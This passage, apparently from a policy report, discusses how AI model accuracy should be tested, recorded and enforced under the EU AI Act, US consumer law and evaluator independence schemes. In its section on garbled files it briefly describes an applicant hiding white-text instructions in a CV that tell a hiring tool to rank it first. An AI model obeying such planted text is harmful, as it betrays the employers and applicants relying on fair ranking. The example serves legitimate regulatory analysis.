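But logs also have gaps. The adapted harness passes along reasoning that ARC Prize can't see, so the record behind the higher score is less complete. Developers have commercial reasons to hide reasoning, and a standard could allow this if the report lists what is missing.

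Outsiders also need a description of the test. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, propose a questionnaire of 27 questions, some mandatory and some recommended, in five groups:

- **Context:** who made the test, when and for what purpose.
- **Scope:** which abilities and properties it measures.
- **Structure:** where the questions and reference answers come from, and whether they change over time.
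- **Method:** who or what judges the answers, and what access to the model the test needs.
- **Alignment:** the evidence that the test is reliable, valid and robust.

The question about purpose is especially useful for comparisons, because a developer's internal test may favour speed and detailed diagnosis, while a buyer choosing between models needs a test that shows clear differences under conditions like those of the planned use. Bordes and colleagues, who work at Meta, tried the questionnaire on tests as different as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and MT-Bench, in which a language model judges conversations. Each run also needs its own record, because a factsheet describes the test and most of its entries would be the same for both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores.

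### A minimum record

The record below combines these proposals with the sources of difference described earlier. The examples are for the tax assistant.

| Entry | Example | What it lets an outsider check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, host and dates | Dated version, not "latest"; one named host; 3–5 November | Whether two reports tested the same thing |
| Harness | Code version, full instructions, tax-rate database, memory limited to the current conversation | Whether the model had the same help as its competitors |
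| Effort and cost | Medium effort; average of $0.04 per question | Whether a higher score came from more computing |
| Attempts | Three per question, first one counts; no reruns except after network faults | Whether the score includes second chances |
| Safeguards | On; 6 refusals, no substitute model | Whether the named model gave every answer |
| Earlier attempts | Two other versions tested, with their scores | Whether the developer chose the best of many |
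| Results by question | Code, answer, score and grader's decision for all 300 | The total, its margin of error and paired comparisons |
| Logs | Complete except for the model's hidden reasoning | The causes of failures |
| Test description | Completed factsheet | Whether the test suits the reader's purpose |

A product name does not identify the exact version tested. "GPT-6.2", for instance, covers both Astra and the cheaper Sol. Many developers also offer a general name that always points to their newest version, so a long test run under that name may start on one model and finish on another. If a developer offers no dated version, testers should record that, and readers should treat the score as valid only for the dates of the test.

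The testing software can save most of this automatically, so it takes little work. Reviewing the logs for personal data before sharing them takes much more.

### When to test again

A full retest after every change would be wasteful, since developers may adjust a service many times a month. The amount of retesting should depend on what the change can affect:

| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| New weights, including further training under the same name | Full test |
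| New harness, instructions, tools or memory settings | Full test of the product |
| New default reasoning effort | Full test at the new setting |
| New host, hardware or serving software, or a compressed model | Paired comparison on a sample; full test if the results differ |
| New safeguards | Questions on the affected subjects, plus a sample of ordinary ones to find unnecessary refusals |
| New price or page design | None |

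For a hosted model, this works only if the developer announces changes. A tester can look for unannounced changes by regularly running the same private set of control questions. The tax company would need about 450 control questions to have an 80% chance of noticing a four-point change in accuracy, assuming that about 9% of results differ between the old and new versions, as in the earlier comparison of two assistants.

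If the company ran the control tests every week and treated each statistically significant difference as an alarm, it would expect two or three false alarms a year even if the model never changed. It should therefore repeat the control test after an alarm, and run a full retest only if the difference appears again.

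## What the law requires and how it can be enforced

Developers have little reason to announce every change to a hosted model, or to pay for a retest, unless a contract or a law makes them. The EU's AI Act will do so for some products. Its accuracy and robustness rules cover only high-risk systems, which are those used for a purpose the Act lists, such as sorting job applications, or as safety components in regulated products. In the United States, authorities have instead acted against companies that advertised accuracy figures they could not support.

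### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle, but sets no numerical threshold. Under Article 8, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, so the requirement can become stricter as models improve.

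The second paragraph requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as national measurement institutes. The Commission does not have to publish a test itself, and the Act sets no pass mark for any resulting benchmark.

The third paragraph requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Accuracy alone can be meaningless, as with the cancer test that never finds cancer, so a useful declaration for a hiring tool would also give its recall and precision. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or robustness. The instructions go to the employer and normally aren't given to applicants.

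The fourth paragraph, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with them. Providers may use backup systems to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must also control feedback loops, such as when a hiring tool learns from its own shortlists. Taken literally, "as resilient as possible" would require a provider to keep adding safeguards for as long as any improvement was possible. The word "appropriate" in the first paragraph presumably limits this requirement, but the article doesn't specify how.

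The fifth paragraph requires systems to be resilient to outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities. The attacks it lists include inputs designed to cause mistakes and tampering with training data.

Unlike China's standard for public chatbots, Article 15 sets no pass marks. Its first paragraph is closest to the view that requirements should depend on the use, and its second is closest to the view that standards should specify the evaluation method.

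### Garbled files and hidden instructions

Nolte, Rateike and Finck distinguish the fourth paragraph from the fifth by whether the cause of a problem is accidental or deliberate. A hiring tool that misreads a CV because the scan is crooked has a robustness problem, whereas an applicant who hides white text in the file telling the tool to rank it first creates a cybersecurity problem. Copying every keyword from the job advertisement is harder to classify, because the applicant wants to influence the ranking but uses the tool as anybody might.

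How a weakness is classified has legal consequences. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a product that meets certain conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the same rule to the AI Act in July 2026 to make it easier to find. No equivalent rule exists for accuracy or robustness, so a provider could save work by treating a borderline weakness as a matter of cybersecurity.

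Standards bodies are also dividing the work. Cybersecurity has a separate draft standard, CEN's *prEN 18282*, which went out for public enquiry in May 2026. If the committees don't agree on which standard covers cases such as copied keywords, both may fail to require a test for them.

### How a standard helps a provider

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities must presume that a system following a harmonised standard meets the requirements that the standard covers. A text goes through four steps before it has this effect:

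1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard.
2. They draft it, hold a public enquiry and publish it.
3. The Commission checks whether the text accurately reflects the Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

The presumption matters most in a dispute. If a regulator doubts a hiring tool whose maker followed a cited standard, the regulator has to show that the tool does not meet the legal requirements, whereas a maker that used its own method has to defend that method. But a standard that covered only how to measure accuracy would arguably create no presumption that the measured level was appropriate.

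For some systems, standards also determine whether the provider may assess itself. An outside assessor under the Act is called a notified body.

| System | Rules apply from | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as sorting CVs | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as identifying faces at a distance | 2 December 2027 | The provider may do so if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
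| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Depends on the law for that product |
| Everything else, including the tax assistant | Never | Nobody |

The dates come from the amended Article 113 in the Official Journal. The maker of a hiring tool may assess the tool's conformity itself, whether or not it follows a standard. Following a standard gives the maker a presumption of conformity, which protects it in a dispute but doesn't change the assessment procedure.

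Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The EU's AI Act keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer applies standards or Commission specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements for such systems. These requirements include accuracy and robustness, so no manufacturer can use the option until standards or specifications cover both.

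### The late standards on accuracy and robustness

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. The Commission then updated its request with a new deadline, which has now passed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new deadline as August 2025, while a presentation published by the Council of the EU gives it as August 2026.

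Accuracy and robustness originally shared a draft, prEN 18229-2, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry dates from May 2025. By July 2026, a list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's government, gave that number to a text on transparency and included no part on accuracy or robustness. On 4 August, two new projects began: prEN 18229-4 for accuracy and prEN 18229-5 for robustness. (DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, but with an abstract about transparency. Anyone who orders it to read about accuracy will probably get the wrong document.)

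The committee gives no reason for the change in its public entries, but a likely reason is the form of the Commission's request. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts, lists five items that the series has to cover: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The series now has one part for each. Separate parts also allow the easier subjects to go ahead. The logging draft went out for enquiry in May 2026, and the enquiry on human oversight ended on 7 October. DIN lists no draft yet for accuracy or robustness.

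The standards may not be ready in time. The best guide to how long the remaining work could take is EN 18286, CEN and CENELEC's quality management standard. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) expected to open its enquiry within weeks. Luxembourg's list shows it as published by July 2026, while European Parliament Research dates publication to October, so it took roughly nine to twelve months from enquiry to publication. If the accuracy draft went out for enquiry in January 2027 and took as long, CEN and CENELEC would publish it between October 2027 and January 2028. At best, the Commission would have about two months to review it before the rules apply to hiring tools.

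This estimate already allows for a faster procedure. In 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let AI standards skip the final formal vote after a positive enquiry, and called this an exceptional and temporary measure. The Commission could also write common specifications, which would create the same presumption of conformity.

According to its abstract, published in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 4 will provide requirements and guidance on accuracy that are not specific to any sector. Such a general standard can cover how to choose and report a metric, but it can hardly set one error rate that suits hiring, medicine and border control. Each provider will probably still have to justify its own level of accuracy after the standard is published.

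The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July amendments only gave the EU more time. The timetable supports her second point, since a delay helps providers only if the missing standards arrive before it ends. It is harder to judge whether the Act demands too much on accuracy, because nobody yet knows what the standard will require.

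Other critics object to how the standards are made. A nongovernmental organisation complained that private bodies were drafting rules with far-reaching effects and that the Commission had not done enough to make the process open and inclusive. In a decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration but asked the Commission for more transparency. Cost is one barrier for outsiders, since DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight, whereas the AI Act is free to read.

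### One model in a hiring tool

Suppose a small software company builds a CV-sorting tool on a large developer's language model and sells it to a supermarket chain. The European Commission's *AI Act* page names CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The duties are divided as follows:

| Party | Main duties | Duty on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model's abilities and limits for companies that build on it; agree in writing what help they will get | None for sorting CVs |
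| Software company (the provider) | Manage risks, assess the tool, register it and monitor it after sale | Everything in Article 15 |
| Supermarket chain (the deployer) | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, tell applicants that it is in use | None of its own, but it must monitor how the tool works |

If the developer updates the model and the tool becomes less accurate, the software company is responsible, because Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the tool's lifecycle. Article 25 protects the company by requiring a written agreement in which the developer and the company specify the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. The article doesn't expressly mention advance notice of updates, so a small company would have to negotiate for it with a much larger developer. In July, the European Parliament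 and Council made breaches of Article 25 punishable by fines, which strengthens the small company's position.

If the supermarket instead has its staff use a general chatbot to rank applicants, it would have to meet Article 15 itself, because a business that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer would then have to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough. The supermarket would then still have to meet Article 15, but would have no right to the information it needs to do so.

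Products already on sale are largely exempt. If the company sells the first copy of its tool before 2 December 2027, it can go on selling the same design without meeting Article 15 until it makes a significant change to it. This exemption rewards companies for releasing products just before the deadline. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For language models, how long the exemption lasts depends largely on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change, which the amended text doesn't settle. A regulator would have good reason to count it, since a new model can change the result for any applicant even if the screen looks the same.

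### The gap for general-purpose models

Article 15 does not apply to the language model itself. The most capable models come under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. The developer must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Article 55 sets no required level of accuracy or robustness.

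The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as a good accuracy standard would, but these evaluations test for dangerous abilities rather than everyday mistakes. A developer could therefore comply with the whole code even if its model often gave the wrong filing deadline.

The code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but European Parliament Research points out that only the standards bring a presumption of conformity. Article 40 also allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any.

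Leaving accuracy out of the rules for models is reasonable when a company builds a model into a product with a specific purpose, such as a hiring tool. A model has no single purpose, so nobody can state what accuracy would be appropriate for it, but the company can state this for its own tool. The argument fails when people use the model directly. If a person asks a chatbot about tax or voting, nobody has a duty under Article 15, because the chatbot isn't on the high-risk list and its developer's evaluation duties concern other dangers.

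### Inspections and fines

Who enforces Article 15 depends on who built the system. National authorities supervise the software company. If the model's developer sold its own hiring tool, the Commission's AI Office alone would supervise it. A national authority that suspects a problem with such a tool can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must reply within four months.

The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office extensive powers over the systems it supervises. It can:

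- demand information and access to a system, with explanations of how it works
- order a company to preserve data and documents
- enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms
- appoint outside experts
- make a company's promises legally binding
- order corrections, or remove a system from the market.

The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The software company, with a turnover of €8 million, could therefore pay at most €240,000, while a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could pay €300 million. Giving authorities misleading information carries a lower maximum of €7.5 million or 1%. The AI Office can also force a company to cooperate by imposing daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, which would be about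 €1.4 million a day for the large developer. Breaches of the duties on general-purpose models carry fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

These powers let a regulator check a declared figure for itself. Suppose the company states in the hiring tool's instructions that the tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 90% of CVs. The regulator runs the tool on 1,000 new CVs and finds agreement on 84%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 86%. Chance alone can't explain the gap. The company could still reply that the regulator used CVs from another industry, or recruiters with different standards. If the instructions describe the test behind the 90%, the regulator can rule out this defence by repeating the test under the same conditions.

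In practice, the regulator will find it harder to punish a low level of accuracy than a false declaration. Without a standard or an official threshold, it would have to use the harm to applicants and the accuracy of competing tools to argue that 84% is not appropriate, and a court might disagree.

### Two American cases about accuracy claims

American consumer law already works mainly through declarations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims and requires companies to have evidence for what they advertise. States have similar laws. Two cases concerned figures for accuracy:

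| | Pieces Technologies | Workado |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Texas attorney general, 2024 | FTC, 2025 |
| Product | Summaries of patients' conditions for hospital staff | Detector of text written by AI |
| Advertised figure | Fewer than one severe hallucination in 100,000 | 98% accuracy |
| Tested figure | None published | 53% on general text |
| Fine | None | None |

At least four large Texas hospitals were using Pieces' product. The attorney general investigated and concluded that the company's figures were likely inaccurate, but did not publish a separate error rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled. Under the settlement, if the company advertises such a figure again, it must either disclose what the measure means and how it was calculated or have an independent auditor substantiate the product's performance.

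Under the rule of three, supporting a severe error rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independently checked summaries with no severe errors. The claim also depends on who decides which errors are severe. If reviewers counted a missing allergy as minor, the rate could look low while patients remained at risk. The settlement didn't establish the true rate, but it addresses this weakness by requiring the company to disclose how it defines a severe error.

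The Workado case was simpler because the FTC had a test result. According to the FTC's complaint, Workado advertised its detector for many kinds of writing, but the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify academic text. On general text it was right 53% of the time, little better than guessing if half the texts come from AI. In effect, Workado had used an accuracy figure from the model's intended domain to advertise the detector for uses outside it. The final order forbids Workado from making accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to notify customers and report to the FTC on its compliance. Each violation could bring a civil penalty of more than $50,000.

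### Duties to perform and duties not to mislead

Liability for false claims has practical advantages because it covers any product, including general chatbots and the tax assistant, and doesn't depend on a finished standard. The authority needs to show only that the company lacked evidence for its figure, not how accurate the product should have been. EU consumer rules also prohibit misleading commercial claims.

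Its main weakness is that a company can avoid liability by giving no figures. If Workado had called its detector "advanced" instead of 98% accurate, the FTC would have had a much weaker case against the same product. A developer's warning that its chatbot can make mistakes is true however many it makes. Enforcement also comes after people have bought the product, and neither company paid a fine for its first offence.

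Binding duties apply before a sale, even to companies that make no claims about their products. In the EU, however, these duties cover only the uses listed in the law, most providers assess their own compliance, and the required level of accuracy and robustness is still undefined.

The third paragraph of Article 15 combines the two approaches by requiring a provider to state a figure that authorities can then test. A legislator could extend that duty to widely used products outside the high-risk list without first deciding how accurate each should be. Companies would then gain nothing by staying silent. The tax company, for instance, would have to publish its 84% figure, measured by a standard method, and would be liable if the figure was false.

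Such a rule would still allow a company to sell a bad product with an honest label. That may be acceptable for the tax assistant if customers see the figure and can choose another product. An honest declaration is not enough for the hiring tool, because the supermarket chooses the tool and its errors harm the applicants. The law also needs to set a minimum level of accuracy for that tool, and somebody has to decide what "appropriate" means before December 2027.

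## Who should run the tests

To check whether a model meets legal accuracy requirements, a developer can test it in-house, pay an outside evaluator or submit it to a government body. A buyer can also make testing a condition of the contract. The choice of tester determines what the tester can see and how far others should trust the result.

### Developers testing their own models

Developers have better access to their models than anyone else. They can test every version before release, read reasoning that they hide from customers and search the training data for test questions. OpenAI's staff, for example, worked out why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so badly on ARC-AGI-3. Self-testing also adds little expense, because developers already run tests to choose between versions.

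But a developer benefits from a high score. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warned in 2024 that companies evaluating themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders. Even an honest company can be more forgiving. Suppose 20 of the tax assistant's 300 answers are borderline. If the company accepts 15 and an outsider would accept five, the company's score will be more than three percentage points higher.

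Outsiders can rarely check such figures. Stanford HAI, a research institute, points out that companies do not release reproducible evaluations of their models' safety. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The Workado case shows how far an advertised accuracy figure can be from the truth.

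Some internal tests should arguably stay private. NTIA notes that pressure to open up to outsiders may discourage rigorous self-examination, since a company that must publish every failure has a reason to look for fewer. A standard could let companies keep these diagnostic tests private and require outside checks only for figures they publish or use to show compliance.

### Outside evaluators and their independence

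An outside evaluator can count a model's wrong answers with only a customer's access. But if the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer receives every question. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as much as model owners do, because without that privacy people can't fully trust the evaluators' independence or results.

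In September 2026, several leading AI companies called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company. More than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, responded by signing the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies may not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
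- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may remove material only for a limited set of reasons, such as security and privacy, and through a process with a time limit.
- Companies may not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and funding arrangements must give evaluators confidence that their money will continue.
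- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

The letter concerns dangerous capabilities, safeguards and harmful incidents, and does not mention accuracy. Its first four conditions would also suit an accuracy test, but the fifth requires more than most accuracy tests need. Apollo Research, an evaluator that has taken steps towards becoming embedded, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version misses dangers that arise inside a company during development. That argument has little force for accuracy, because a customer can get a wrong tax answer only from a version the company has released.

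Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the employment check in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that the standard doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. He imagines a man who leaves the AI company he founded with his sister and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is testing his sister's model, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

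Requiring evaluators to wait before they can work for a company they have tested would deal with the problem of job offers. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address, because an evaluator who hopes to test next year's model knows which results the developer would like, even if nobody mentions them. A standard could reduce this pressure by having developers pay into a common fund and letting a separate body assign the evaluators.

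For now, American companies choose their own testers. Six of them signed a White House accord in September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a form of self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They concern safety controls, so a company could keep them all without anyone measuring its chatbot's error rate.

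### Why access and credentials are not enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to ensure that outside evaluators' access to AI companies produces useful results. The distinction between access and evidence also applies to accuracy. An evaluator could spend six months inside the tax software company, with every log available, and still not measure an error rate. The study of voting questions measured error rates for major chatbots without placing anyone inside the companies that built them.

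The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. The example is relevant to accuracy because an auditor could check a hiring tool's score carefully and never look at the applicants it handles worst.

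A narrow test still has an advantage. CDT (2025) notes that assessment against a defined standard can be a compelling reason for specific action, such as requiring a company to fix a system or keeping the system off the market. A regulator can act more easily on a score of 84% where the standard requires 90% than on a long report of concerns. CDT's two points support using a precise test whose scope someone outside the industry has reviewed.

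The European Commission is working on requirements for who may evaluate general-purpose AI models. At a July 2026 workshop attended by experts from 19 organisations, its AI Office presented a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published with the workshop report in October, states that evaluators should have expertise in the subject and in testing, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants asked the office to clarify several points, including how to score financial and management independence, and the office says its views may change.

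The proposal covers only models with systemic risk, so it concerns dangerous capabilities, but its criteria would be easy to apply to accuracy tests. An organization that evaluates tax answers would need tax advisers instead of biologists, and it would need to be just as independent of the developer.

### What governments can test

The US government has unusual access to unreleased models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that drafted AI 800-2. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024 and later renegotiated them. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released.

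These evaluations focus on national security. Developers frequently provide the centre with models that have reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Removing safeguards helps to show what a dangerous user might achieve. Removing them for an accuracy test would be a mistake, because customers use the version with safeguards and experience any unnecessary refusals they cause.

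A government body doesn't depend on developers for its income, but it can come under political pressure. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the government could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

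The same story reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The centre has published some guidance since, including the November draft on uplift, but this covers how to test models and doesn't show buyers how any model performed. The White House has been secretive about its own tests too. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that it finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing models' hacking abilities. It had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping test questions secret protects the test, but the results are useless for comparing products if the metrics are secret too.

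Voluntary submission limits what government testers can find out. NIST (2024) explains that its Information Technology Laboratory tests only the systems that owners submit. In the ARIA programme, participants may also stay anonymous. Suppose five tax assistants are 90% accurate and five are 75% accurate. If only the makers of the better five submit them, the published results will show an average of 90%, and customers of the other five will not learn how accurate theirs are.

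Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the EU's AI Office has been able to run its own evaluations of general-purpose models since August 2026, so it doesn't have to wait for developers to volunteer. She argues that access alone will not be enough, because developers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. For accuracy, the choices would include the scoring rule and the number of attempts, which a standard could specify.

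### Tests that buyers require

A buyer can test a product on the buyer's own work. In March 2026, CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government. The memorandum covers USAi, a platform through which federal agencies try out and adopt AI. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans to evaluate performance, security and functionality in users' real workflows. The plans include guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. According to GSA, CAISI will also help it select and interpret benchmarks, and the two will write checklists for other agencies.

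This arrangement comes closest of the American ones to testing accuracy and robustness. For example, an agency that answers letters about pensions can test a model on real letters, with their spelling mistakes and missing details, and measure how often its draft replies are wrong. The announcements describe planned methods but no results, so it is too early to judge whether agencies will refuse products that do badly.

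Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing American law on procurement and performance measurement already gives agencies the authority to require such tests. A tax office's contract could require 90% accuracy on 1,500 hidden questions before the office pays, require a retest whenever the supplier changes the model, and let the office cancel if the product fails. A small accountancy firm has much less power to negotiate such terms with a large developer, and would have to rely on a test someone else paid for.

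Buyers have a good reason to look for errors that would harm them. They have less reason when the errors would harm someone else, as with the supermarket's hiring tool. A manager who has already announced a purchase may also not want to find errors.

| Tester | Access | Main incentive | Cost | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including training data and hidden reasoning | A high score | Low, because it tests anyway | Frequent tests that outsiders can rarely repeat |
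| Paid evaluator | Anything from a customer's to a senior employee's, depending on the agreement | Future work | $30,000 in the earlier example of 1,500 questions | Useful accuracy studies, but new agreements mostly concern dangers |
| Government body | Unreleased models, if developers agree or the law requires it | Public duty, with some political pressure | $10 million a year for the US centre | More than 40 US evaluations by May 2026, focused on national security |
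| Buyer | The finished product and the buyer's own questions | Avoiding errors it would pay for | One test per buyer, unless buyers share | Federal methods in preparation |

A standard can combine these testers by having the developer run the large test and an outsider repeat a small part of it with new questions. The small test can be enough to reveal a problem. Suppose the tax company reports 92% on 3,000 questions and an evaluator gets 86% on 300 new ones of the same kind. The margin of error around the difference is about four points, so chance is unlikely to explain the six-point gap.

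### How other fields accredit laboratories

A town that wants to test its drinking water for lead can choose a laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, instead of investigating the laboratory itself. The standard has requirements for impartiality, staff, equipment, methods and records. Assessors from an accreditation body visit the laboratory, watch its staff at work and check that they can do the tests. NIST runs one such accreditation programme in the United States.

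Accreditation covers a list of particular tests. A laboratory accredited to measure lead can't claim accreditation for pesticides unless assessors have also checked its pesticide testing. For language models, a sensible entry on the list might be "accuracy of short factual answers, scored against an answer key". "AI evaluation" would be far too broad, because a laboratory that is good at finding security holes may not be good at grading tax advice.

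Accredited laboratories must also monitor their results, including by comparison with other laboratories where possible. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends samples of the same water to many laboratories, which measure the lead without knowing the right answer. One common measure of agreement is

E = (x − r)/√(Uₓ² + Uᵣ²),

where x is the laboratory's result, r is the reference value and each U is the margin of error of one of them. A value between −1 and 1 is satisfactory.

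The same formula can compare two evaluators, using one evaluator's result as the reference. Suppose one measures the tax assistant's accuracy at 84% and the other at 78%, each using its own set of 300 questions. Their margins are about 4.1 and 4.7 points, so E is 6/6.3, just under 1, and the results are compatible. With 3,000 questions each, the margins shrink and the same gap gives an E of about 3, so something other than chance must explain it.

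In NIST's shared evaluations, one tester measures many systems with the same tasks and data. This makes the systems comparable but can't show whether another tester would get the same scores.

### When two evaluators should agree

Evaluators could find the cause of a gap in their results by comparing their work in stages. In a hypothetical example, each stage uses 3,000 questions and lets the evaluators make more of their own choices than the one before.

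| What the evaluators do | First evaluator | Second evaluator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the same stored answers | 84% | 83% | 1 point |
| Put the same questions to the model with their own software | 84% | 81% | 3 points |
| Write their own questions as well | 84% | 78% | 6 points |

Grading accounts for about one point of the gap, the software and settings for two, and the questions for the remaining three. The second evaluator probably writes harder questions, and shared rules for writing them would narrow the gap more than a better grader would.

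Before a standard could expect two evaluators to agree, several things would have to exist:

- a fixed version of the model that stays available until both have finished
- a protocol that specifies the harness, effort setting, number of attempts and scoring rule
- a set of answers that experts have already graded, for checking each evaluator's grader
- a pool of secret questions of known difficulty, from which both can draw
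- a reference model that every evaluator tests regularly, as laboratories test the same water
- an organiser that runs the comparisons and does not sell evaluations itself.

The minimum record described earlier would supply part of this. Of the missing pieces, the graded answers and the reference model are the easiest to create, while the pool of questions is the most expensive because it must be continually renewed.

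Two evaluators who make no mistakes will still rarely get identical scores for the same assistant. If its true accuracy is 84% and each evaluator draws a different 300 questions, their scores will differ by more than two percentage points about half the time. A standard should therefore require scores to agree within a stated margin.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's help. NIST's website lists CAISI evaluations of two models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2. An evaluator can keep the questions on its own computers, and others can repeat the test on the same weights. That also makes open-weight models the natural choice for a reference model.

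Getting anyone to act on a bad result is harder when a model can be downloaded. The developer may be in another country or out of business, and nobody can recall the copies that people already have. Companies also compress these models or train them further, so a score applies only to the files tested. A report can identify each file by its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its checksum will almost certainly change.

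Whoever offers the model to users therefore has to test it. If the tax company downloads an open model and trains it on tax cases, it has to test the resulting assistant, just as it would with a rented model. A host that sells access to an open model should report results for its own service, since hosts can get quite different scores from the same weights.

A public body or a group of buyers could still save these companies money by testing the original model once. If 200 companies each paid $30,000 to test the same weights, they would spend $6 million on work that one evaluator could do for $30,000. The evaluator could also publish a few hundred practice questions with the original model's answers. Each company could run these questions on its own copy before testing its product. A score much lower than the original model's would suggest a fault in the company's compression or software.
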